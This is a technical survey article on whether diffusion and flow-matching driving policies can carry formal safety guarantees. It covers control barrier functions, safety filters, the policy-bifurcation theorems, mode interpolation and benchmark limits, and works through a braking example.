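# Can generative driving policies be both flexible and formally safe?

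## Generative driving policies and formal safety guarantees

An automated car's driving policy is the function that turns its observations into motion. The input may be raw camera images and laser scans, or a summary of the scene that gives the lanes, the route, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The output is either a planned trajectory, which lists where the car should be over the next few seconds, or a direct control command, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. For a long time, people wrote driving policies by hand, using rules and cost functions. Neural networks that learn policies from recorded driving now compete with hand-written ones, and some of the strongest use the mathematics of image generators to draw a plan at random from a learned probability distribution.

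Policies of this sort are generative policies. Their attraction is that the distribution can have several peaks. Behind a parked van, with another car approaching, a human driver might pull out briskly or might wait, and a policy that has learned both responses can propose both. Each distinct likely behaviour is a mode, and a policy with more than one mode is multimodal. (Many engineers also use "multimodal" for a system with several kinds of sensor, which is a different matter.)

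A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that the car never breaks a stated rule as long as stated assumptions hold. Control engineers have been writing such proofs for cruise control and lane keeping since the 2010s. Training a network on data does not produce one, and whether a car can have such a proof and keep the variety of a generative policy's behavior is still in dispute.

### Learning to drive by imitation

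The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which fits a network to pairs of situations and expert responses so that it reproduces the responses. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that this kind of imitation spares engineers from writing an explicit reward, but they also list several drawbacks. Demonstrations are costly and sometimes poor, and they include few dangerous events. The trained policy also drifts: a small steering error puts the car slightly off any path a human took, the unfamiliar situation makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors compound. Specialists call this covariate shift. It is a form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training data.

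Comparing predicted trajectories with recorded ones does not reveal this kind of drift. It appears when the policy's own decisions determine the situations it faces next, which is why Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, treat closed-loop planning as the real problem. They also observe that most earlier learned planners relied on hand-written rules to refine or select the network's output, which brought back the rigidity that learning was meant to remove. Their Diffusion Planner was an attempt to plan without such rules.

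### From noise to a trajectory

A trajectory is a list of numbers. Eight waypoints with two coordinates each make sixteen numbers, or one point in a sixteen-dimensional space. Most points in that space are physically impossible trajectories, in which the car jumps from place to place. The trajectories people actually drive in a given scene occupy a few small regions, roughly one for each mode. A generative policy must turn random points into trajectories from those regions, in the right proportions.

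Diffusion models learn this by running the process backwards. During training, a computer takes a recorded trajectory $x^{(0)}$ and corrupts it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x^{(t)} = \alpha_t\, x^{(0)} + \sigma_t\, \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the degree of corruption, not driving time. At $\sigma_t = 0.6$, for example, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8, so each coordinate is multiplied by 0.8 and then gets added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the network's rescaled units. At $t = 1$ only noise remains. The network receives the corrupted trajectory, the noise level and a description of the scene, and it learns to recover the original trajectory by minimizing squared error.

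From the network's guess $\mu_\theta$ at the clean trajectory, Zheng and colleagues compute the quantity that drives generation, the score:

$$s_\theta = \frac{\alpha_t\,\mu_\theta - x^{(t)}}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The score approximates the gradient of the log-probability, so it points in the direction a noisy trajectory has to move to look more like something a person would drive in this scene. The policy produces a plan by denoising. It starts from pure noise, computes the score, takes a small step, lowers the noise level and repeats. In the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, an ordinary differential equation governs the steps, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness, and different starting points can end in different modes. Their model generates the future trajectories of neighbouring vehicles together with the car's own, which lets it represent cooperation between them.

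Each denoising step requires a pass through the network, and a moving car has little time to plan. In *DiffusionDrive*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the delay by adding a standard diffusion model to an existing planner. Twenty steps took 130 milliseconds and slowed the system from 60 plans a second to 7. They then reduced the number of steps by starting closer to the final trajectory. They clustered the training trajectories into 20 typical ones, added a little noise to each, and trained the network to denoise from there. The new model needed only two steps, which took 7.6 milliseconds, and the whole system ran at 45 plans a second.

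Flow matching reaches the same destination by a more direct route. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) introduced the method, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes it as a simple regression: the network learns a velocity field, which assigns to every point in the space of trajectories a direction and speed of travel, such that a cloud of random points carried along by the field ends up distributed like the data. In the common straight-line version, training pairs a noise sample $\varepsilon$ with a recorded example $z$, picks a point on the line between them, and fits the network $u_\theta$ to the constant velocity along that line:

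$$x_t = t\,z + (1-t)\,\varepsilon, \qquad u_\theta(x_t, t) \approx z - \varepsilon$$

Time runs opposite to the diffusion convention, with noise at $t = 0$ and data at $t = 1$. Generation follows the learned velocity $u_\theta$ in steps of size $\delta$, by $x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, u_\theta(x_t, t)$. Many noise-data lines cross at each point, and the network can only learn their average direction there, so the learned paths bend even though each training line is straight. One large step is therefore somewhat inaccurate, and several smaller steps do better.

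In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-matching policy on about 35 hours of simulated city driving. The policy outputs 64 future pairs of acceleration and curvature, covering 3.2 seconds, but the car executes only the first pair before replanning, twenty times a second. In 400 urban test episodes, the collision rate was 9.25 per cent when the policy generated each plan in one step and 3.75 per cent when it used ten steps, which took about 25 milliseconds a plan. The team attributes most of the remaining collisions to aggressive simulated drivers who left the car no way out. For reproducibility, the team always starts generation from the zero vector instead of random noise, so the policy yields exactly one plan per scene. Flow matching can represent several distinct manoeuvres for the same scene,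 but whether a given car can produce them depends on how its designers sample.

Neither recipe checks a safety rule. Both losses reward resemblance to recorded driving, and a trajectory can closely resemble good driving while still clipping a bumper. Engineers can steer the sampling steps toward low-cost trajectories, a technique called guidance, but this does not guarantee that the cost reaches zero. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) calls the gap between strong average-case performance and missing worst-case guarantees a central barrier to deployment, and *ASAP* (2026) raises the same problem with the newest few-step generators. The problem is becoming practical, since *BridgeGuard* (2026) notes that large-scale studies of diffusion planners already cover real-world deployment.

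### What a formal guarantee consists of

A guarantee has three parts: a model, a specification and a proof.

The model is a mathematical description of how the car and its surroundings can move. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses the general form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. The state $x$ contains the relevant quantities, such as speeds and distances, and $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change. The command is $u$, while $f$ describes what happens with no command and $g$ describes how strongly the command acts. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies this form to cruise control, treating the two cars as point masses on a straight line. The state is the two speeds and the gap, the command is the force at the wheels, and the car in front may accelerate or brake in any way within fixed limits.

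The specification is the mathematical statement of what counts as safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 distinguished safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. A car that stays parked in a garage can satisfy a specification that only forbids collisions, so a safety proof does not establish that the car will reach its destination.

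The proof then shows that every motion the model permits satisfies the specification, but this guarantee applies to a real car only if the model's assumptions hold. If a real tyre grips less than the model assumes, the car may crash even though the proof is correct.

Guarantees also differ in strength. A worst-case guarantee covers every starting state in a given set and every disturbance within given bounds. The cruise-control proof is of this type because it holds even if the lead car brakes as hard as its limits allow. An almost-sure guarantee holds with probability one, so exceptions are possible but have probability zero, like a dart hitting one exact point on a board. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which applies barriers during denoising, states its main theorem in roughly this form ("with almost probability 1"). The probability refers to the random sampling procedure,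 and the theorem covers the planned states it produces, not whether the physical car follows them.

A probabilistic guarantee allows a small failure rate but puts an upper limit on it. For example, if the chance of a violation is at most one in a million per kilometre, a fleet that drives a billion kilometres could still have a thousand violations on average. The guarantee must also specify the distribution of situations over which the probability is computed, and it no longer applies if situations on the road follow a different distribution.

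### Safe sets and control barrier functions

Ames, Coogan and colleagues distinguish the allowed states, in which the car is breaking no rule at this moment, from the safe set, a subset of the allowed states from which the car can go on breaking no rule. If the rule is to avoid collisions, a car travelling at 15 metres per second with a stopped lorry 5 metres ahead is in an allowed state, but it is outside the safe set because no driver could prevent the crash. They require the safe set to be forward invariant, which means that a car that starts inside the set stays inside at all later times.

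Such a set can be described by a single function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a smooth set is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing wherever $h = 0$. This condition is awkward for a controller, which would do nothing until the last instant. Some later methods required that $h$ never decrease, even far from the edge. This is safe but far too strict, because a car could never close a gap, even one of two hundred metres.

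Control barrier functions settle on a limit between the two. The function $h$ may shrink, but only at a rate that itself falls to zero at the edge:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, usually $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for some constant decay rate $\gamma$. A function $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality. With the linear choice, if $\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$ at all times, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so an $h$ that starts positive never becomes negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues add two results that explain the method's popularity. For closed and bounded safe sets under mild conditions, $h$ must be a CBF if any controller achieves safety, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. And if sensor noise or a modelling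 error pushes the car slightly outside the set, commands that satisfy the inequality steer it back.

Finding $h$ is the hard part. One construction starts from an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h$ at each state as the smallest margin that would occur if the car began the manoeuvre there. If $h$ is positive, the car can perform the manoeuvre safely. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes a safe set by solving an equation over the whole state space, which requires more computation.

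Once $h$ exists, using it is cheap. At each instant the policy proposes a command $u_{\text{policy}}$, and a small optimisation problem picks the closest command that respects the barrier:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in the command $u$, and the constraint is linear in $u$ because the model is. A proposal that already satisfies the constraint passes through unchanged. Ames, Xu and colleagues report that controllers of this form have run on scale cars and a walking robot at 200 to 1,000 updates a second. The program also works regardless of how the proposal was produced. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, placed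 one around black-box legacy controllers, and the proof still held. A diffusion model is also a black box, and much of the later work on generative driving starts from that observation. A component outside the policy that corrects its output in this way is called a safety filter.

### A braking example

Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 25 metres behind a stopped car, with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 6) = 225/12 = 18.75$ metres. The emergency-manoeuvre construction gives the barrier at once: under full braking the smallest gap is the final one, so

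$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{12} = 25 - 18.75 = 6.25 \text{ metres}$$

where $D$ is the gap and $v$ the speed. The cruise-control barrier of Ames, Xu and colleagues reduces to this formula when the lead car stands still and the required time gap is zero.

Now let the car brake at rate $b$. The gap closes at 15 metres per second. Meanwhile braking shortens the stopping distance, at a rate of $vb/6 = 2.5b$ metres per second. So $\dot{h} = -15 + 2.5b$. With a decay rate of 1 per second, the barrier condition reads

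$$-15 + 2.5\,b \;\ge\; -6.25, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad b \ge 3.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Suppose the policy proposes constant speed, $b = 0$. The quadratic program overrides it and returns the nearest permitted command, braking at exactly 3.5 m/s². Had the policy proposed braking at 4, the filter would have left it alone. At the same speed, other gaps give other minimum rates:

| Gap (m) | Barrier $h$ (m) | Least braking allowed (m/s²) |
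|---|---|---|
| 33.75 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 11.25 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 18.75 | 0 | 6 |

The required braking rises smoothly to the brakes' maximum at the edge of the safe set. Below 18.75 metres, the condition requires more braking than the car can produce, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the policy in the example keeps proposing constant speed, the filter's braking rises from 3.5 to about 5.1 m/s² over the first two seconds, then decreases as the car slowly approaches the obstacle.

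The designer can choose the decay rate within wide limits. In the same situation, a rate of 0.5 per second requires braking at 4.75 m/s², while a rate of 2 per second requires only 1 m/s². All three settings keep the modelled car from hitting the modelled obstacle, but they differ in how early the filter intervenes and therefore in how much freedom it leaves the policy.

The example also shows how much the guarantee depends on its other two parts. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is just over 28 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time. Yet the barrier value, computed for dry tarmac, is still 6.25, which counts as safe. The specification is also a choice between reasonable rules. So far the rule has been that the gap never drops below zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues use a stricter one, a time gap of 1.8 seconds, based on the rule of thumb that the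 distance between two cars in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 15 m/s this rule requires a gap of 27 metres, so the car at 25 metres breaks it despite being safe under the first rule.

The barrier has to account for brake limits from the start. In the cruise-control simulations, the first version of the controller had no bound on wheel force and kept its distance by exceeding comfort limits on acceleration and braking. The second version capped both at 0.25 g and used a barrier that accounted for the cap. It began braking earlier and met every constraint.

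### What the standard benchmarks measure

Most evidence about learned policies comes from shared tests such as nuPlan and Bench2Drive. nuPlan puts a planner into simulated versions of recorded real-world scenes and scores safety, progress and comfort. In its closed-loop tests, the planner continues from wherever its earlier decisions have put the car, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded motion or follow a simple car-following rule, depending on the version. Bench2Drive is also closed-loop. It runs in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial sensor images, and reports results separately for each driving skill.

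NAVSIM is harder to classify. The policy receives a real recorded scene once and outputs a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. The resulting PDM score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Liao and colleagues describe this as non-reactive simulation with closed-loop evaluation. NAVSIM is not closed-loop in the stricter sense, in which the car's actions change what happens next, because other road users don't react to the plan and the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes.

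All three report averages over a finite set of scenes, which can hide failures in individual scenes. DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a record at the time among planners with an image network of that size. *DriveSafer* (2026) later plotted DiffusionDrive's scores scene by scene and found many zeros, which a plan can receive for causing a collision or leaving the road.

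## Why a car needs several possible manoeuvres, and why that makes proof harder

A benchmark that samples a limited number of scenes can miss a failure that happens only in a narrow band of starting positions. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved that under fairly ordinary conditions a large class of driving policies must fail in this way. Their example is an obstacle in the middle of a road with room to pass on either side. The car should pass on whichever side of the centre it starts. If the steering command changes gradually with the starting position, then from some position near the centre the policy steers almost straight ahead, and the car hits the obstacle.

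The argument applies to continuous policies, where a small change in the state produces a small change in the command. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions. The exact condition is Lipschitz continuity, which means that moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the output by at most $Ld$, for some fixed number $L$. The smallest such $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant, and it is the function's steepest slope.

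### Why a continuous policy can be forced into an obstacle

Imagine a row of cars across the road in front of an obstacle, one for every possible starting position, all running the same policy. Because the policy and the physics are both continuous, the row can bend and stretch but never break. Suppose the left end passes the obstacle on the left, the right end passes it on the right, and a few seconds later every car is on the open road beyond. Since the row started in front of the obstacle and ended up past it without breaking, part of it must have gone through the obstacle.

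Zou and colleagues make this precise with a notion they call contractibility. A set of states is contractible if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the allowed states. A loop around an obstacle cannot. They consider all the pairs of state and time that the cars pass through, and show that this collection must be contractible when five conditions hold:

- the policy is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state;
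- the equations of motion are Lipschitz continuous in the state and the command;
- no car ever leaves the allowed states;
- every car reaches the goal region by a fixed time;
- the goal region is itself contractible.

This leads to their suboptimality theorem. Suppose the best trajectory is worked out separately for each starting point. If these trajectories pass the obstacle on different sides, and so form a collection that is not contractible, no continuous policy can reproduce them. A continuous policy can instead send every car round the same side, but some cars then take a much longer route, and the policy earns a lower reward.

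The infeasibility theorem adds a sixth condition, that the set of starting states is not contractible, and no continuous policy can satisfy all six. The set might, for instance, include a ring of starts all the way round the obstacle. A continuous policy would have to move this ring to the goal as an unbroken loop, which it cannot do without crossing the obstacle. A warehouse robot might well start from any side of a pillar, but a car usually approaches an obstacle from one direction, so the suboptimality theorem is probably more relevant on the road.

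The fourth condition matters as well. The theorems rule out a continuous policy that takes the better side from every start, always arrives and never crashes, but neither rules out a continuous policy that sometimes stops. A car that brakes to a halt in front of the obstacle avoids a crash but never reaches the goal. Once a car is too close to stop, however, its only option is to choose a side.

To test the idea, Zou and colleagues trained a policy that computes several candidate commands, gives each a weight, and executes the one with the largest weight. When a different candidate takes the largest weight, the command jumps, which they call a policy bifurcation. In a simulated task with a stationary obstacle, they started the car one centimetre left of centre, at the centre, and one centimetre right of it. The bifurcated policy switched sides within those two centimetres, while policies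 from two standard reinforcement-learning methods blended left and right steering near the centre and drove straight on. In a second task, with a vehicle approaching from the side, the bifurcated policy jumped from going first to giving way, while the standard policies passed through every acceleration in between.

In tests from random starting positions, however, one of the continuous policies had looked just as safe as the bifurcated one, because the dangerous starts covered less than a centimetre and were almost never chosen. The team also ran both kinds of policy on a wheeled robot moving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. The continuous policy avoided the obstacle from starts at the sides but hit it from a central start, while the bifurcated policy avoided it from all of them. This was a low-speed demonstration, and the team reported no failure rate. The bifurcated policy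 also learned safety through penalties, so its safety has been tested but not proved.

The band of starting positions that lead to a crash can be thin. A car 1.8 metres wide hits a bollard 0.2 metres wide if their centres pass within 1 metre of each other. If moving the start by one metre shifts the passing position by at most 200 metres, the start must move by at least 2/200 of a metre, or one centimetre, to change from passing 1 metre to the left to passing 1 metre to the right. Every start in between leads to a crash. A policy that responds more sharply to the starting position can have a thinner band, but every continuous policy that uses both sides has one.

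A policy does not have to be random to avoid this problem. The bifurcated policy gives exactly one command in each state, and it works because that command can jump between neighbouring states. The theorems can also apply to a generative policy. The flow-matching policy of Ceresini and colleagues has a fixed starting point, so its output is a deterministic function of the scene, and the theorems apply if that function is continuous. A policy that draws fresh noise each time can choose either side from the same state, but the same difficulty then arises in how its command depends on the noise.

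### Probability between two good manoeuvres

Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass the bollard 2 metres to the left and half pass 2 metres to the right. A network that outputs a single trajectory and minimises squared error will predict the average, which runs straight into the bollard. *RAPiD* (2026), which speeds up diffusion planners for driving, cites this averaging between valid modes as a reason to prefer generative planners. They are much less prone to it, but it can still happen.

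Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* They studied generators that draw noise from a single Gaussian and pass it once through a network. Such a generator is a continuous map $g$ from noise to samples. If some noise values lead left and others lead right, the values between them lead to the gap, and the steepness of the map determines how much probability falls there. For any set $A$ of outcomes, and the larger set $A_r$ of everything within a distance $r$ of it, they proved

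$$P(A_r) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\mathrm{Lip}(g)} + \Phi^{-1}\big(P(A)\big)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is the map's Lipschitz constant.

In the bollard example, suppose the generator outputs the position at which the car passes the bollard, with left and right equally likely. Let $A$ be the set of safe passes on the left, and let $r$ be the 2 metres between these and the safe passes on the right. The inequality then gives a minimum crash probability of $2\Phi(1/K) - 1$, where $K$ is the generator's steepest slope in metres per unit of noise. For large $K$ this is about $0.8/K$, so at least 8 per cent of the plans hit the bollard when the slope is 10, and at least 0.08 per cent when it is 1,000.

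To reproduce the recorded distribution exactly, the map has to be far steeper. For two equally likely Gaussian modes a distance $D$ apart, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, Salmona and colleagues derived

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \;\ge\; \sigma\, e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

With modes 4 metres apart and a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the required slope is about $2 \times 10^{13}$, far beyond any practical network. The drivers in this example would hit the bollard about 3 times in 100,000, and even to match that rate, a network would need a slope of about 25,000.

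Diffusion and flow-matching models have a way round this limit, because they apply the network many times and the slopes multiply. If the velocity network has a slope of at most 10, a sampler with $N$ equal steps has a slope of at most $(1 + 10/N)^N$. For the bollard this gives:

| Sampling steps | Steepest possible slope | Minimum crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 36 | 2.2% |
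| 10 | 1,024 | 0.08% |
| Unlimited | 22,026 | 0.004% |

Salmona and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained three kinds of model on 50,000 samples from two well-separated Gaussians. A variational autoencoder, which uses its network once per sample, put many samples in the gap between the Gaussians. A generative adversarial network, also a single-pass model, avoided the gap but lost parts of the distribution. The diffusion model recovered both modes, but in a later test on images of digits it produced the modes in the wrong proportions.

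The table matters for driving because there is pressure to use fewer sampling steps. In *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion*, Regmi and Li (2026) trained an image model that can sample in 128 steps, two steps or one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a one-step driving policy in *Real-Time Generative Policy via Langevin-Guided Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*. In highway and junction simulations, it earned about 28 per cent more reward than its diffusion-based predecessor and took 84 per cent less time per decision. Average reward does not show how often a policy chooses an action between two manoeuvres, and sampling in a single step gives it the least opportunity to avoid doing so.

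A designer can lower the minimum crash probability in two ways without making the network steeper. One is to start from something other than a single Gaussian, as DiffusionDrive does with its 20 typical trajectories, so that the choice of side can happen before denoising begins. The other is to give up variety. If the one-step sampler in the table passes on the right only 1 per cent of the time, its minimum falls from 7.2 to about 0.6 per cent, and if it never passes on the right, the minimum is zero.

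### Why diffusion models still land in the gap

The table gives lower limits, and trained diffusion models can do worse. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples they drew from it fell between neighbouring modes, where there was no training data. They call this mode interpolation, and it became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap between modes. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 Gaussians, it occurred only between nearest neighbours.

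The cause lies in the function that the network has to learn. Suppose the two good passing positions are at $-1$ and $+1$ in the network's rescaled units. In the notation used earlier for diffusion, the best possible guess at the clean position, given a noisy one, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x^{(0)} \mid x^{(t)}\big] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t\, x^{(t)}}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

At a noise level of $\sigma_t = 0.6$, this curve crosses the midpoint with a slope of 2.2, which is easy to learn. At $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the slope is about 100. As the noise disappears, the slope keeps growing and the ideal function turns into a step, but a network learns a ramp instead. Near the end of denoising, the network pulls any sample still on the ramp towards an in-between position. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the exact one, the in-between samples vanished.

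They also found that, for a sample in the gap, the network's prediction of the final result keeps changing during the last denoising steps. Discarding samples that behaved this way removed 95 per cent of the bad samples in the three-Gaussian test and kept 98 per cent of the good ones. On generated images of hands, where the errors were missing or extra fingers, the figures were 80 and 81 per cent. A planner could use such a check to reduce risk, but these error rates are much too high to support a safety guarantee.

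Later work supports the explanation but has only partly fixed the problem. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the learned score smoother, by penalising large network weights or using less data, and got more in-between samples. Their training method, which encourages a sharper score, cut such samples by up to about a quarter. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) explores using the score's second derivative to sharpen it between modes. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) steers the sampling steps instead, though Bhosale and colleagues observed that this can make the model lose modes.

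Smoothness is hard to remove because it is also useful. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) showed that a smoothed score can explain how diffusion models create new examples instead of copying their training data. A planner needs to create new paths too. However, a smooth score blends two recorded paths in the same way whether they pass the bollard on the same side or on opposite sides. Blending two paths on the left probably gives a good new path, but blending a left pass with a right pass gives a path that hits the bollard.

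For a formal guarantee, the most important result from Bhosale and colleagues is a lower bound on the model's probability density at a distance $\delta$ from the region where the data lie:

$$p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; C\, \exp\!\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right) > 0$$

Here $C$ is the smallest density on the edge of that region, $S$ is an upper limit on the size of the score, and $L$ is the score's Lipschitz constant. The score is the slope of the log-density, so limiting it limits how fast the density can fall and keeps the density above zero. Better training can make a plan through the bollard very rare, but under the bound's assumptions it cannot make one impossible. The measured rates in this research come from toy distributions and images, so they do not predict how often a driving planner makes this mistake. The bound is more general, so a worst-case guarantee needs a further mechanism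 to reject or correct bad plans.

### Changing sides halfway

A drive may be bad even if every plan is good, because a car usually executes only the beginning of a plan before it replans. A policy that samples a new plan each time can go left in one and right in the next.

Suppose the car is two seconds from the bollard, heading straight for it, and must move at least 1 metre to either side to miss it. It replans ten times a second, and each plan moves it sideways at 1 metre per second. If it keeps to one side, it moves 2 metres and passes safely. If each plan picks a side at random with equal chances, most of the sideways movement cancels out. The car then misses the bollard only if at least 15 of the 20 plans choose the same side, which has a probability of about 4 per cent. It hits the bollard the other 96 per cent of the time, although it would have passed safely if it had kept following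 any plan from the first half-second.

Robotics experiments show that this problem occurs in practice, even though real policies should be less prone to it because they respond to the car's position, and a drift to the left usually makes the left side more attractive. *SanD-Planner* (2026) describes a diffusion planner for mobile robots in which a separate network picks the best of several sampled paths. When the network picked afresh at each step, the robot alternated between the two sides of symmetrical obstacles such as pillars and often collided with them. Giving the planner the velocity from its previous plan improved its performance.

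A policy can still switch between manoeuvres after the randomness is removed. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026), a robot used a simple rule that always selected the candidate direction closest to the goal. Because the candidates moved as the robot moved, its choice changed 55 times in one comparison, against 10 with a learned policy, and in one case the robot hit an obstacle.

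In driving, *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) addresses the same instability by matching new candidate trajectories to the previous plan, and introduces a measure of consistency between successive plans. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) shows a planner keeping to one manoeuvre for two seconds in each of three recorded scenes. But the car's position at each step came from the recording, not the planner's earlier choices, so the test could not show whether the planner would drift off course.

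But a car that holds to its earlier choice may react late when another driver closes the gap. One compromise, used for robots in *MARS Policy* (2026), is to keep several modes at ambiguous decision points and act deterministically elsewhere. A safety proof must also cover the rule for keeping or changing a manoeuvre. Showing that each plan is safe if the car follows it to the end does not cover a car that follows only the first tenth of a second of each plan before replanning. A safety filter adds another complication, because its corrections can push a plan the wrong way round an obstacle.

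### Generative planners with only one manoeuvre

All of this assumes that the planner has several modes, which many planners may not. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Imitation Bottlenecks* that ordinary imitation training discourages variety, even in a diffusion model, because each recorded scene contains only the trajectory $\tau^*$ that the driver took. For that scene the training distribution is a single spike, $p_{\text{data}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau - \tau^*)$, and the model that fits it best puts all its probability on $\tau^*$. This is a form of mode collapse, in which a model loses modes that it should have.

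Strictly, the argument holds only if the model treats every scene as unique. If many nearly identical scenes had different outcomes, a model could learn from them that both are possible. In practice such near-duplicates seem to be rare. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in robot manipulation, comparing generative and ordinary regression policies on 28 benchmarks. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it either way. With the robot placed exactly on the line of symmetry, all of the many plans sampled from a flow-matching policy went to the same side. Averaging 64 sampled actions lowered the success rate only from 97 to 95 per cent. If the samples had been split between the two sides, their average would have fallen in between and the robot should have failed much more often.

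Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, because in a space with so many dimensions the training set seldom contains two conflicting actions for similar observations. Their policies learned to switch actions abruptly between nearby states, and the regression policies did so just as well as the others. This abrupt switching is close to what the obstacle theorems require, but a steep continuous switch still has a thin band of bad states in the middle.

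Song and colleagues measured how much a driving planner's candidate trajectories vary. They divided the average distance between the candidate positions at a given moment by the candidates' average distance from the car, and capped the result at 1. On recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, DiffusionDrive scored 0.15, barely more than the 0.13 of SparseDrive, a planner without diffusion. Their own system, DIVER, scored 0.21. It trains on several reference trajectories per scene, then uses reinforcement learning to reward candidates that are far from one another and penalise those that come too close to obstacles. When they added DIVER to SparseDrive on Bench2Drive, the diversity score on recorded clips rose from 0.21 to 0.35, and the share of routes completed in the closed-loop test rose from 16.7 to 21.6 per cent.

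The route results suggest that the extra variety did no harm and may have helped, but the training also rewarded safety directly, so the results cannot separate the two effects. The diversity score is weaker evidence because DIVER's training rewards nearly the same quantity. The score also measures how spread out the candidates are, not how many distinct manoeuvres they include. Suppose there is a bollard 20 metres ahead, and three of six candidates pass 2 metres to its left and three pass 2 metres to its right. Their score is about 0.12. Six candidates that stay in one lane and differ only in speed, spaced about a metre apart along the road, get the same score even though they offer only one way past the bollard.

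## The view that training and steering are enough

A planner can propose many manoeuvres, but the car executes one plan at a time, and that plan has to be safe. The most direct approach is to improve the policy itself by training it on better examples, steering its sampling away from unsafe plans, and rewarding it for good outcomes. Researchers who work this way offer test results instead of a proof, though few argue outright that a proof is unnecessary. They mostly imply it by treating a higher benchmark score as if it meant a safer car. Engineers at Bosch, Horizon Robotics and Qcraft co-wrote some of the main papers, but those papers state no company position on whether a proof is needed.

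### The case for a better driver

On this view, most danger comes from poor driving, so a policy that anticipates hazards well removes most of it. In the braking example, the safety filter intervened only because the policy proposed holding a constant speed 25 metres behind a stopped car. A good driver would have slowed down well before that. Braking late and hard also increases the risk of being hit from behind, which the filter's barrier did not model.

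Hand-written rules encode guesses about ordinary traffic. Tan, Zheng and colleagues, in *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling*, grant that rules handle most driving, but argue that they take a lot of engineering and generalise poorly to busy, fast-changing scenes. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence for this in 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle about a metre wide, which often drives in bicycle lanes. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane, scored 92.8 out of 100 on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes, when the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion. On the delivery data it scored 81.0, while Diffusion Planner, retrained for the task, scored 92.1.

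PLUTO is a learned planner with a rule-based final stage. The rules raised its score on Val14 from 88.9 to 92.9 but lowered its score on the delivery vehicle from 87.8 to 83.5. Engineers might have prevented the drop by writing better rules for bicycle lanes.

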